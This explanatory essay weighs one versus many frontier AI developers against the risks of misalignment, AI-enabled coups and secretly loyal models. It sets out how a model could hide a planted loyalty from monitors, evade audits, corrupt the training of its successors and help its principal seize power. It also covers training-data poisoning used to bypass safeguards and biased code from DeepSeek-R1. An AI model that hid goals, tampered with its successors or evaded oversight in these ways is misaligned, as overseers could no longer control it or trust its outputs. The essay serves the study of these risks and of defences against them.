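People who favor having several developers reply that competition can also reduce the danger. A company has a reason to find and publicize faults in a rival's model, while a sole developer could hide its own. If one company showed experimentally that standard training produces AI systems that seek power, the others would find it harder to ignore the problem. If one company made a safe system that also sold well, its rivals could no longer claim that safety costs too much. Customers would have a selfish reason to prefer the safe system, since a misaligned one might work against them.

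People who want fewer developers doubt that a company would share a solution to alignment, because it could be worth a fortune. Customers have shown little interest in alignment so far. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, without any obvious loss of business. Perhaps only a few hundred experts could judge whether a company had really solved alignment, so customers would have to rely on a regulator or a testing body. And if a company's evidence persuaded governments to stop its competitors from training new models, safety would come from government restrictions rather than from the market.

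This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether one aligned AI system can make up for several misaligned ones. Suppose that five developers each have a 40% chance of building an aligned system, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 1%. With a single developer, both chances are 40%. Five developers are therefore better if one aligned system can protect everyone from the other four, while one developer is better if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Even then, the single developer's 60% chance of failure would be a terrible risk.

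People who expect that a single failure could cause a catastrophe think attack is easier than defense. A hostile AI might need only to release a disease or threaten a few powerful people, while defenders would have to stop every attempt. The case for fewer developers may grow stronger as AI improves. While models are too weak to cause a catastrophe alone, people can learn from their failures, and having several developers produces more evidence and ideas. Once a single system could design weapons that nobody can defend against, each extra attempt to build one becomes much harder to justify. Since nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, people who fear misalignment most tend to want limits on the number of developers beforehand.

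## Why does fear of concentrated power favor many developers and wide access?

If there are fewer frontier developers, fewer people control the strongest AI. People whose main fear is concentrated power think this could make a coup possible even in a long-established democracy, because someone with capable enough AI would no longer need much human help to seize or run a country.

### Why coups need cooperation

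No ruler can fight, police a country and collect its taxes alone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has always limited what rulers can do. The report, published by the research organization Forethought, gives an example from 1973, when President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy gave up their posts rather than obey. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but public anger forced Nixon to accept a new one.

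Soldiers can refuse too, though they often wait to see what other soldiers do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army may go along, so a tenth of the army could be enough to carry out a coup even if most soldiers would have preferred the old government.

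The plotters then need the rest of society to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent became so widespread that the country returned to a more democratic government.

Elected leaders can also stage an "executive coup" by gradually removing the limits on their power, as happened in Venezuela. They need loyal judges, legislators and officials to do this, and opponents have many chances to resist. Davidson thinks established democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive ones.

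### AI systems that openly obey one leader

AI could let leaders act without other people's cooperation by replacing those who might refuse. Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for AI systems that obey one leader or a small group. This loyalty can be open, unlike a secret loyalty. The danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can do a soldier's job.

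In one of the report's scenarios, tension rises between two powers and a government rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders, including ones that help him stage a coup. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president no longer needs them.

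Davidson told AXRP that nobody has ever expected a military drone to check whether an order is legal, and that a president could argue that robot soldiers should work the same way. He thinks such soldiers would violate the intention of the United States Constitution, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid them.

Even well-meaning developers would struggle to write a better rule. If a president and a court disagree about what the law requires, a robot told to follow the law still has to choose between them. The robot may also be unable to tell whether its commander is lying about the situation. In a war or another emergency, governments would probably spend less time on these questions.

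Davidson suggests that a leader could carry out a coup with the loyalty of only 10% of the robots if developers had designed the other 90% to do nothing when people dispute who is in charge. After the coup, the new ruler could replace striking workers, and eventually his own allies, with AI. The kind of discontent that ended military rule in Ghana would then have much less effect.

Solving alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, since a coup leader wants obedient AI. A coup could still succeed if the AI were secretly misaligned. A president might seize the country with a robot army that he wrongly believed was loyal, and later lose control of the country to it. The coup would have made an AI takeover easier, so people who fear AI takeover most also have reason to prevent coups.

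### Exclusive access

A few people with exclusive access to much stronger AI could also seize power without first putting loyal AI into the army or the government. Opponents with equally good AI could use it to spot the plot and plan a response.

Forethought expects the gap between developers to grow. Fewer organizations will be able to afford the largest training runs, which were forecast in 2024 to cost over a billion dollars each by the start of 2027. Governments may merge projects for security reasons. The biggest change could come when AI does all AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months. A company four months ahead of its rivals could have a lead as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

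There are also reasons to expect AI development to become less concentrated. The report notes that only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider these trends weaker than the pressures toward concentration, but their case relies heavily on AI research accelerating, and three years of progress in four months would be nine times the usual pace. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before offers some support, but it is far short of a ninefold increase.

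Access to the best models could also narrow within a company. Many employees currently use new models months before the public does, sometimes without the usual safeguards. If AI replaces most of the researchers, fewer employees will need the best models. The company may also restrict dangerous abilities to prevent misuse, while its chief executive demands an exemption. These restrictions could concentrate power if they apply to everyone except the people at the top.

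Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI might command an enormous workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if such systems were as efficient as the human brain. The copies could design weapons without human engineers who might alert the public, or hack robots the army already uses. They could also plan a political campaign and look for weaknesses in a constitution.

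Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He thinks plotters would most obviously use it to work out how to get AI loyal to them into the army and government. If they relied only on exclusive access, they might need AI that could invent and build powerful new weapons in secret, which is a much stronger assumption.

### How likely does Davidson think a coup is?

Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%. He gave no timeframe and called the number "very made up". He gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover.

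Davidson thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that anyone would take a flagrant step, such as installing a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If each of these had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%. He also wondered whether to add together the risks from company leaders and heads of state, which would raise the total. His estimate is better evidence of how seriously he takes coups compared with AI takeover than of how likely either is.

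### What the coup report would share, and with whom

The report recommends sharing access to frontier AI widely, but how widely depends on what the AI can do. Forethought distinguishes four kinds of capability:

| Capability | Recommended access |
|---|---|
| Military research | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee development and use |
| Cyberattack and cyberdefense | First the people who protect critical systems, then wider access |
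| AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Political strategy, forecasting and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise many independent groups, including all political parties |

A capability is most dangerous when only one actor has it. If nobody is supposed to have it, the safeguards must be unbreakable, because anyone who breaks them becomes the only one with access. The report would therefore give dangerous capabilities to several trusted groups and have more than one of those groups monitor how people use the capabilities.

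When AI is used for strategy, those groups should get the same level of access as company executives and the head of state. If an opposition party had an AI adviser as good as the president's, it could notice that an obscure change to election law would help him stay in office. Computing power also matters, because a president who could run a million copies of the model would still have a large advantage over a party that could run only ten.

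The wide access that Forethought recommends doesn't require open weights, since developers could provide it while keeping every frontier model on their own servers. Forethought wants developers to protect their weights and suggests offering models without safeguards only through monitored services. The report also mentions a possible route to a coup in which someone releases a powerful model's weights to set loose a power-seeking AI, which later hands power back to that person.

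The report also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. Davidson suggests that one company's model could control a robot while another company's model could shut it down. He thinks two separate developers would provide many of the benefits of having several. That is far fewer than the ten developers in the earlier examples of misalignment risk, so people who fear a coup don't necessarily need to favor a market with many developers.

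### One Western project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider four effects of merging the West's frontier developers. They call their work a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them, but teams within the project might still compete. Regulators could also slow several companies down without merging them. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much.

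In a race with China, merging American AI companies would let the United States pool its AI chips and perhaps extend its lead. A longer lead could let it pause for safety work later, when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly more efficiently. It might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large American project could lose some of its advantage to bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas. And if the government had merged the companies to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

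A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller companies. The government could instead provide strong security for each company or require it by law. Davidson and Hadshar think that stealing a single project's weights would be more difficult but that China would try harder to do it. A merger is therefore more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

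On power concentration, they are more confident about the direction of a merger's effect, though not its size. A merger would remove the rivals best placed to expose a developer's misconduct. Rivals also have to compete for customers, which gets better AI to more people at lower prices, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, since fewer projects would be competing for the president's attention. The company and the state would then be less able to check each other.

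Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would clearly concentrate power but might not improve safety or security. They also say they put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many others do. Someone who put that risk at 50% might accept the rest of their analysis and still want a merger if they thought it would make AI takeover even slightly less likely.

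They list several findings that could change their minds, such as evidence that the government can secure one project but not several, that regulators can't restrain competing companies, or that a merger would give the United States a much longer lead over China. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well the arrangement is run, so a carefully supervised single project could be better than a group of companies under bad regulation.

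### Why trust competition more than rules?

A single project could operate under rules meant to limit its power. Many companies might be allowed to adapt its models and sell access to them. The law could bar the project from buying media companies or lobbying politicians, and courts and legislators could supervise it.

Forethought has less confidence in such rules than in competition. A company with strong rivals has to offer good products or lose customers. A single project would share its AI only because a policy required it, and its leaders could try to change that policy. The institutions supervising the project might be unable to object if it had become more powerful than they were. Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan that comes close to solving this problem.

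Competition can fail too, since a company that gets far enough ahead no longer has serious rivals. One proposal to prevent this would require the leading developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. This would limit its lead without making the weights public.

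The leading company might try to escape these requirements, as it might any other rules. But its competitors would have the expertise to detect violations and a commercial reason to report them. The requirements would have to take effect before one company became too powerful for the others and the government to restrain.

By August 2025 Davidson was a little more open to a single project. He told AXRP that a very well-designed one could make a coup less likely than it is now, because companies face so few checks. He still thought several regulated developers would probably be safer.

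Some critics object to a single project even if its leaders have good intentions. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticize them, refuse to work with them or fight back. A leader who no longer depended on anyone would not face that pressure. The project would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake, and its leaders might convince themselves that terrible acts were necessary for safety.

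These critics also think that such a project would be illegitimate even if it treated everyone well. Everyone else would be free only as long as the project's leaders allowed it, like a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Running the project through a coalition of countries would help, but citizens would need to approve and supervise it, which would be difficult if AI were advancing very quickly. If the project let other companies sell its models, it would still have the power to stop them. Having several independent projects would reduce the problem, though a group as small as three could still collude.

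### Would wide access also spread weapons?

Advanced AI that protects people from a dictator might also help someone kill millions of them. Giving everyone similar abilities works best when people can use them to stop or punish an attacker. Ten political parties with equally good AI advisers can frustrate one another's plans, but giving ten groups the ability to make a deadly virus doesn't make any of them safer.

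The danger grows quickly with the number of groups that have such a weapon. If each group independently has a 0.1% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is about 0.3% with three groups and about 63% with a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, but for a weapon with no good defense, wide access could be more dangerous than leaving it with a few people, even if those people might abuse it.

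Supporters of multiple developers can reply that they aren't asking for unrestricted release. Five companies could each guard their weights, refuse to help with weapons and give risky capabilities only to approved defenders. Then no company would have the best AI to itself, and terrorists still couldn't download it. Similarly, Forethought suggests giving new cyber capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems.

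Davidson also thinks the people who might stage a coup are harder to keep away from powerful AI than terrorists are. Many people want more power, and some of them already run AI companies and governments, while almost everyone in power wants to stop the few people who want to kill everyone. He said on AXRP that he therefore considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than biological attacks by terrorists, though he hadn't studied the comparison in depth.

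Having several regulated developers would give thieves more places to steal a dangerous model from. The government would also need considerable power to inspect the companies and decide who gets access, and a head of state could use that power to favor allies. Forethought names heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It therefore wants legislators from all major parties to receive information about frontier AI, so that they don't have to rely on the president's account.

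This reply also weakens the case for publishing the weights of frontier models. If sharing with trusted groups is enough to prevent a coup, publication adds danger and little extra protection. But someone who expects the powerful to choose which groups count as trusted may still want the weights public. Davidson thinks preventing open release may or may not eventually become necessary, depending on how far ahead closed models stay and how quickly people build defenses.

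## What is a secret loyalty in an AI model?

An AI adviser protects an opposition party from a president's plot only if it works for the party. If the model were secretly loyal to the president, it could avoid mentioning the change to election law that his plot depended on, and wide access to the model would then help him rather than restrain him.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, the model's principal, could be a foreign state, a company or an executive at the developer. This definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues.

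In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon explains that an attacker gives a secretly loyal model a goal, and the model works out how to serve it. With a standard backdoor, the attacker makes a model respond in a set way to a set trigger. For example, a translation model might garble any document that contains a certain serial number. A secretly loyal model has to represent who its principal is and what he wants, recognize an opportunity to help him, and judge whether acting would reveal the loyalty. The narrowest secret loyalties still work much like backdoors, except that they always benefit a principal.

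A loyalty that the developer discloses isn't secret. For example, a company might state in its model's specification, a document describing how the model should behave, that the model favors the company's own products. Customers could then complain or leave. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones also need technical defenses. Robot soldiers that openly obey a head of state could be just as dangerous, but they fall outside the definition.

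Flattery of users is also different from a secret loyalty, because a model that tells each user what they want to hear has no fixed principal. Praise for one particular person is more suspicious, but it may be neither deliberate nor hidden. In November 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began describing Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Anyone who read the posts could see the bias, and Musk blamed users' prompts for it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

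A model might also become loyal to someone by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that a model could become loyal to its developer's chief executive because fictional characters are often loyal to their creators, or because serving the executive happened to be rewarded in training. The essay calls this an accidental secret loyalty, but under Kwon and colleagues' definition it is a form of misalignment. An accidental loyalty is also less worrying, because an executive who hadn't planned it would be more likely to report it than to use it for a coup. Even so, the essay's guess is that at least two heads of AI companies would side with the AI.

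### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and telling it to answer in one word. The model's reasoning log, which users could read, showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

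The results varied. When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, the model wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

Other tests found similar searches on some subjects but not others. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports them for abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a question about New York's mayoral election, for which the model looked at the polls and then Musk's posts. It noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage could conflict with Musk's vision.

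By 13 July, xAI had said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model. On 15 July, it explained that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had built it, looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. Willison records that xAI added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The line instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

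This case does not prove a secret loyalty, because nobody has shown that anyone at xAI intended the behavior. The system prompt did not mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources representing all sides. Willison thought there was a good chance the behavior was unintended, and guessed that the model had connected its identity with xAI's owner. Users could also read the searches in a log, and looking up Musk's opinions is much less than working to advance his interests.

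The evidence does not rule out intention either. The Decoder noted that xAI had not released system cards, in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model, so outsiders could not easily check the company's explanation. Kwon and colleagues write that the model consulted one individual's views "systematically" before answering some sensitive questions, a slightly stronger claim than the mixed results justify.

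In an earlier incident, in February 2025, a deliberate change to xAI's Grok made it briefly censor answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. If he was right, a single insider could alter a widely used model in favor of two powerful people. But the change affected only the model's instructions, which are much easier to inspect and correct than a loyalty in its weights.

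### How widely the loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes two ways in which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty can affect the model's behavior. At one extreme, the model responds only to a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker, and at the other, it continuously assesses every situation. Action breadth is the range of things the model might do, from one action fixed in advance to whatever it predicts would most help the party it is loyal to.

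Suppose that the principal is Varga, the invented owner of a shipping company. A loyalty at each corner might look like this:

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When the model scores bids for one particular port contract, it gives Varga's company full marks. | When a conversation contains a certain phrase, the model looks for any way to help Varga with the task at hand. |
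| **Wide activation** | Whenever the model judges that a user is choosing a shipping company, it recommends Varga's. | In all its work, the model looks for chances to help Varga. It might soften a critical report, steer an investigator elsewhere, or do nothing because someone would notice. |

A narrow loyalty with a fixed action is predictable, but useless to Varga if the port cancels the contract. The model with wide activation and a free choice of actions could adapt to events he never foresaw. It would also be harder to recognize, because auditors could not look for a single suspicious phrase or repeated answer. Good behavior in a test might only mean that the model detected no opportunity worth the risk.

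### From one loyal model to a seizure of power

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a hidden loyalty could lead to a seizure of power:

1. A company insider, or a foreign state that has hacked the company, gives a model the hidden goal of advancing one person's interests and passing the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems.
2. The model behaves normally while the company relies on AI for more and more of its research, until AI does almost all of it.
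3. The model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share the loyalty.
4. Eventually, all of the company's superintelligent systems serve the same person.
5. Those systems seize power for him.

An attacker who corrupts a model today needs the loyalty to spread to later models, because the company will probably have replaced the corrupted one by the time AI is capable enough to take over a country. A model that helps train its successors could pass the loyalty on without further work by the attacker.

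A secretly loyal model could help its principal in many small ways, but Kwon points out that it can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with how the company builds the next model. Companies can therefore guard that process most closely. This defense would fail if the AI systems guarding that process were already loyal to the same principal.

An executive would have access that a foreign spy might need years to get. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes such an executive, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain, who in July 2027 is afraid of losing control. The scenario assumes that he is hungry for power and will take over if he gets the chance, and it leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is.

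In January 2026, Forethought thought that such attacks could become truly catastrophic only once AI matched human experts in AI research, which would require much more capable systems than those of the time.

### Banerjee's three conditions

In May 2026, Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, argued that three conditions must hold at the same time for a secret loyalty to cause a catastrophe:

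- **Loyalty:** the principal can train the model to be loyal in the way he intends.
- **Concealment:** the model can hide the loyalty from its developer and other legitimate overseers.
- **Capability and affordance:** the model is capable enough, and people use it in the right places, to do serious harm for the principal.

The loyalty condition can fail if the model learns something broader than the attacker wanted. In Banerjee's example, an attacker wants a model to favor North Korea's leader on a few subjects, but the model learns to support authoritarian governments everywhere, which would reveal the attack. Banerjee thinks the condition is already met or nearly met. Kwon is more cautious and expects the broad kind of loyalty to be harder to instill than a simple backdoor.

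An attacker therefore has his own alignment problem, because his AI might only seem loyal, as the president's robot army did. This risk might deter a cautious attacker, but *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Better alignment methods could reduce the risk of AI takeover, but they could also make a reliable secret loyalty easier to create.

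Banerjee is least certain about whether a model could conceal a secret loyalty. A developer can monitor a model's written reasoning and prevent the model from communicating privately. Banerjee compares this to making a spy wear a brain monitor at all times while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. He still expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

He thinks any one of three abilities would meet the capability condition: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control over robots and other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first and considers the threat from persuasion fairly speculative. He thinks secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years.

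### Is a secret loyalty easier to stop than misalignment?

Banerjee argues that it is, for five reasons. One is that models from different companies could check one another, which requires several developers. The other four concern what defenders can do within a single company.

He argues that defenders can list the plausible principals. He counts about 25 who deserve priority, including senior officials in powerful states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Nobody could list all the goals a misaligned model might have.

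Kwon agrees that the list is limited but says that each check takes a lot of work. Auditors can test a suspected trigger by entering it and reading the output. To test for loyalty to a particular minister, they have to compare how the model treats her with how it treats other people in many situations. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, auditors could expect about 20 false alarms from a list of 2,000 people, even if the model were loyal to nobody.

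Auditors may miss a secret loyalty even if they know whom to check for. Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits, which examine only a model's outputs, could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But when Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into small open models for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), such audits largely missed them, even when the auditors knew the principal. A short list of possible principals helps, but auditors still need better tests.

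Banerjee also argues that defenders could create secretly loyal models themselves and learn to recognize the signs. He calls this a weak claim, because knowing how to install a loyalty might not help anyone detect it. Researchers also create other kinds of misaligned models to study them, as in the work on emergent misalignment, so this advantage isn't unique to secret loyalties. Unlike an ordinary training process, an attacker can learn how the defenders' tests work and adapt to them, so Forethought suggests that companies may need to limit who knows the details of their audits.

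He also argues that companies could monitor what people tell AI systems to do. He expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical research, so they would have to give instructions in ordinary language. Reading those instructions could be much easier than understanding the reasoning of a superhuman AI. But Banerjee is especially worried about senior executives, who he says can bypass monitoring. Monitoring would therefore protect a company better from its junior staff than from its leaders.

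Finally, Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch each principal only once. A company can fire an employee who installs a secret loyalty, and prosecutors can charge him, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run. The argument is weaker for foreign states, as Banerjee concedes. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider, but diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a state. A state could accept those consequences and try again through someone else.

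Even when auditors find a loyalty, they may not be able to prove who caused it. If models often became loyal to their makers by accident, a guilty executive could claim that the loyalty was unintended. xAI gave that kind of explanation for Grok 4, and it may well have been true. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as access logs or altered training data.

A secretly loyal AI also has a powerful human ally, which a misaligned AI usually lacks. If the ally is a chief executive, he could give the AI more access or obstruct an investigation. But the AI has to recognize the person it serves, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that defenders could impersonate that person and see how the AI reacts.

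The essay adds that an AI loyal to a person has strong reasons not to kill everyone, because that person and most of what he cares about depend on the world surviving. Someone who mainly wants to prevent human extinction could therefore prioritize misalignment over secret loyalties, even if he thought a secret loyalty was just as likely and no easier to detect.

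## Would more developers or open weights expose a secret loyalty?

People who fear concentrated power hope that several developers and published weights would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty, a model's covert tendency to serve one actor. Rival developers provide other models to compare with a suspect one, and published weights let outsiders examine the suspect model itself.

### How rival models could check one another

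Suppose a port authority uses an AI model to score bids for a shipping contract, and the model secretly favors one bidder. If officials also score the bids with models from two other companies, and neither model ranks that bidder first, they have a reason to investigate.

Banerjee argues that models from different companies could check one another because they are unlikely to share a secret loyalty. A loyalty exists only where someone has planted it, and one attacker would struggle to get into every company. But they may share misalignment. If aligning AI is very hard, every company may fail for the same reason, and their models would be poor judges of one another.

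Let q be the chance that an attacker has compromised a given developer's model. If compromises are independent and one clean model is enough to expose the others, the attack succeeds only when all n developers' models are compromised, which has probability q^n. With an illustrative q of 10%, that probability is 10% with one developer, 1% with two and 0.1% with three, so adding the second developer brings most of the benefit.

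Extra developers have the opposite effect on the risk from misalignment, increasing it if one failure is enough for a disaster. A person's view on the right number of developers may therefore depend on whether they have secret loyalties or misalignment in mind.

Three developers also give attackers three targets, so with a q of 10%, there is a 27% chance that at least one model is compromised. More developers help only if the clean models are good at exposing compromised ones. If each clean model does so with probability d, the chance that a loyalty exists somewhere and nobody exposes it is [q + (1-q)(1-d)]^n - [(1-q)(1-d)]^n. The first term is the chance that every developer's model is either compromised or clean but fails to expose a loyalty. The second term removes the cases in which no model is compromised. The table gives the results for three developers and a q of 10%.

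| Chance that a clean model exposes a loyalty | Chance that a loyalty exists and stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 0% | 27% |

With one developer and no other checks, the chance of an undetected loyalty would be 10%. If each clean model exposed a loyalty less than about 40% of the time, an undetected loyalty would be more likely with three developers than with one. That loyalty would still be less dangerous than one in the world's only frontier model, because its principal would face two rivals.

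Bids are fairly easy to compare, but political advice is harder because honest models often disagree, and a secretly loyal model could simply leave out an inconvenient point. With only two models, a disagreement doesn't show which one is at fault. A third model could help identify it, a benefit that q^n leaves out.

### When the checks are not independent

One attacker might get into several companies. Banerjee himself expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI can automate AI research. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one attacker compromises every developer, on top of the independent 10% risk for each. Even if clean models always detect a secret loyalty in others, the chance that one stays hidden among three developers rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Adding thirty more developers would barely reduce that chance, so better security at each company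 would help more.

An attacker may not need insiders. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, this let users bypass the model's safeguards. Other companies that collected the same text could have had the same problem. It is unclear whether an attacker could plant a sophisticated loyalty this way, because they can't control which data a company keeps or what the model learns from it. Developers may also buy training data from the same suppliers, so *AI Integrity* recommends checking purchased data with extra care.

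Cross-checking also becomes less useful if one company gets far ahead. Weaker models might detect a crude bias in the leader's work but miss a subtle one. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead, so he doesn't expect checks between companies to be enough. He adds that antitrust law is an awkward remedy against a company that is winning on merit.

Rival models can also check only the work that people give them. A port authority can consult three models, but the most dangerous use of a secret loyalty would be inside an AI company, where the model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Few companies would let a competitor's model read their training code. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could also corrupt the company's own monitoring. It advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a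 different source than the AI they evaluate.

### What outsiders found in DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is an example of outsiders finding a hidden bias in a model with published weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, adding details to the instructions that should not have affected the code, such as who the customer was and where it was based. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these details, including one with none, which produced 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model judged how secure the code was. On 85 answers that a person also judged, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

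DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added details. Cyber Daily, a security news site, gives 16% for a Western competitor. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

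The Tibet result rests on 250 answers, about 20 more of which were vulnerable than the baseline would predict. With 121 versions, a few would probably look bad by chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation for a pattern across several groups that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The comparison with other models is less complete because CrowdStrike published the Western models' rates only without the added details. Lawfare, which covers national security, could only assume that those models did better than DeepSeek-R1.

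DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 planned the whole answer in its written reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the published model rather than using DeepSeek's app or API, so it could rule out a separate filter and attribute the refusals to the weights. A customer using the API might have noticed the same behavior but could not have been sure whether it came from the weights or a filter.

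The study does not prove that anyone intended the bias. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate the groups' names with something bad and written worse code as a side effect. Training on insecure code similarly made other models give malicious advice. A deliberate attempt to make some customers easier to hack could produce similar results. The weights do not show which explanation is right, because they contain no record of why DeepSeek chose its training data.

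CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. It showed much the same bias, often more strongly. A company that trains on a rival's outputs may therefore copy the rival's hidden biases, which would make the two models a poor check on each other. Published weights can add to this problem, because a loyalty hidden in an open model could reach the products of every company that adapts it.

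### What published weights add, and what they leave out

Published weights let critics test a model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't close their accounts or quietly replace the model during testing. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another version. After such a swap, an audit of the original would reveal nothing about the model people were using. With published weights, users can compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that they have the version experts examined.

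Publishing a model's weights also gives attackers a model to corrupt. An attacker could train a secret loyalty into it, as Lamerton and Roger did with small open models, and repost it under a familiar name. The checksum would reveal the change, but only to users who compared it with the original developer's.

Having the weights doesn't make a loyalty easy to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They asked an AI agent to investigate each model and gave it ten guesses. Using ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activity did worse than the best tool,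 and on the models trained most effectively not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

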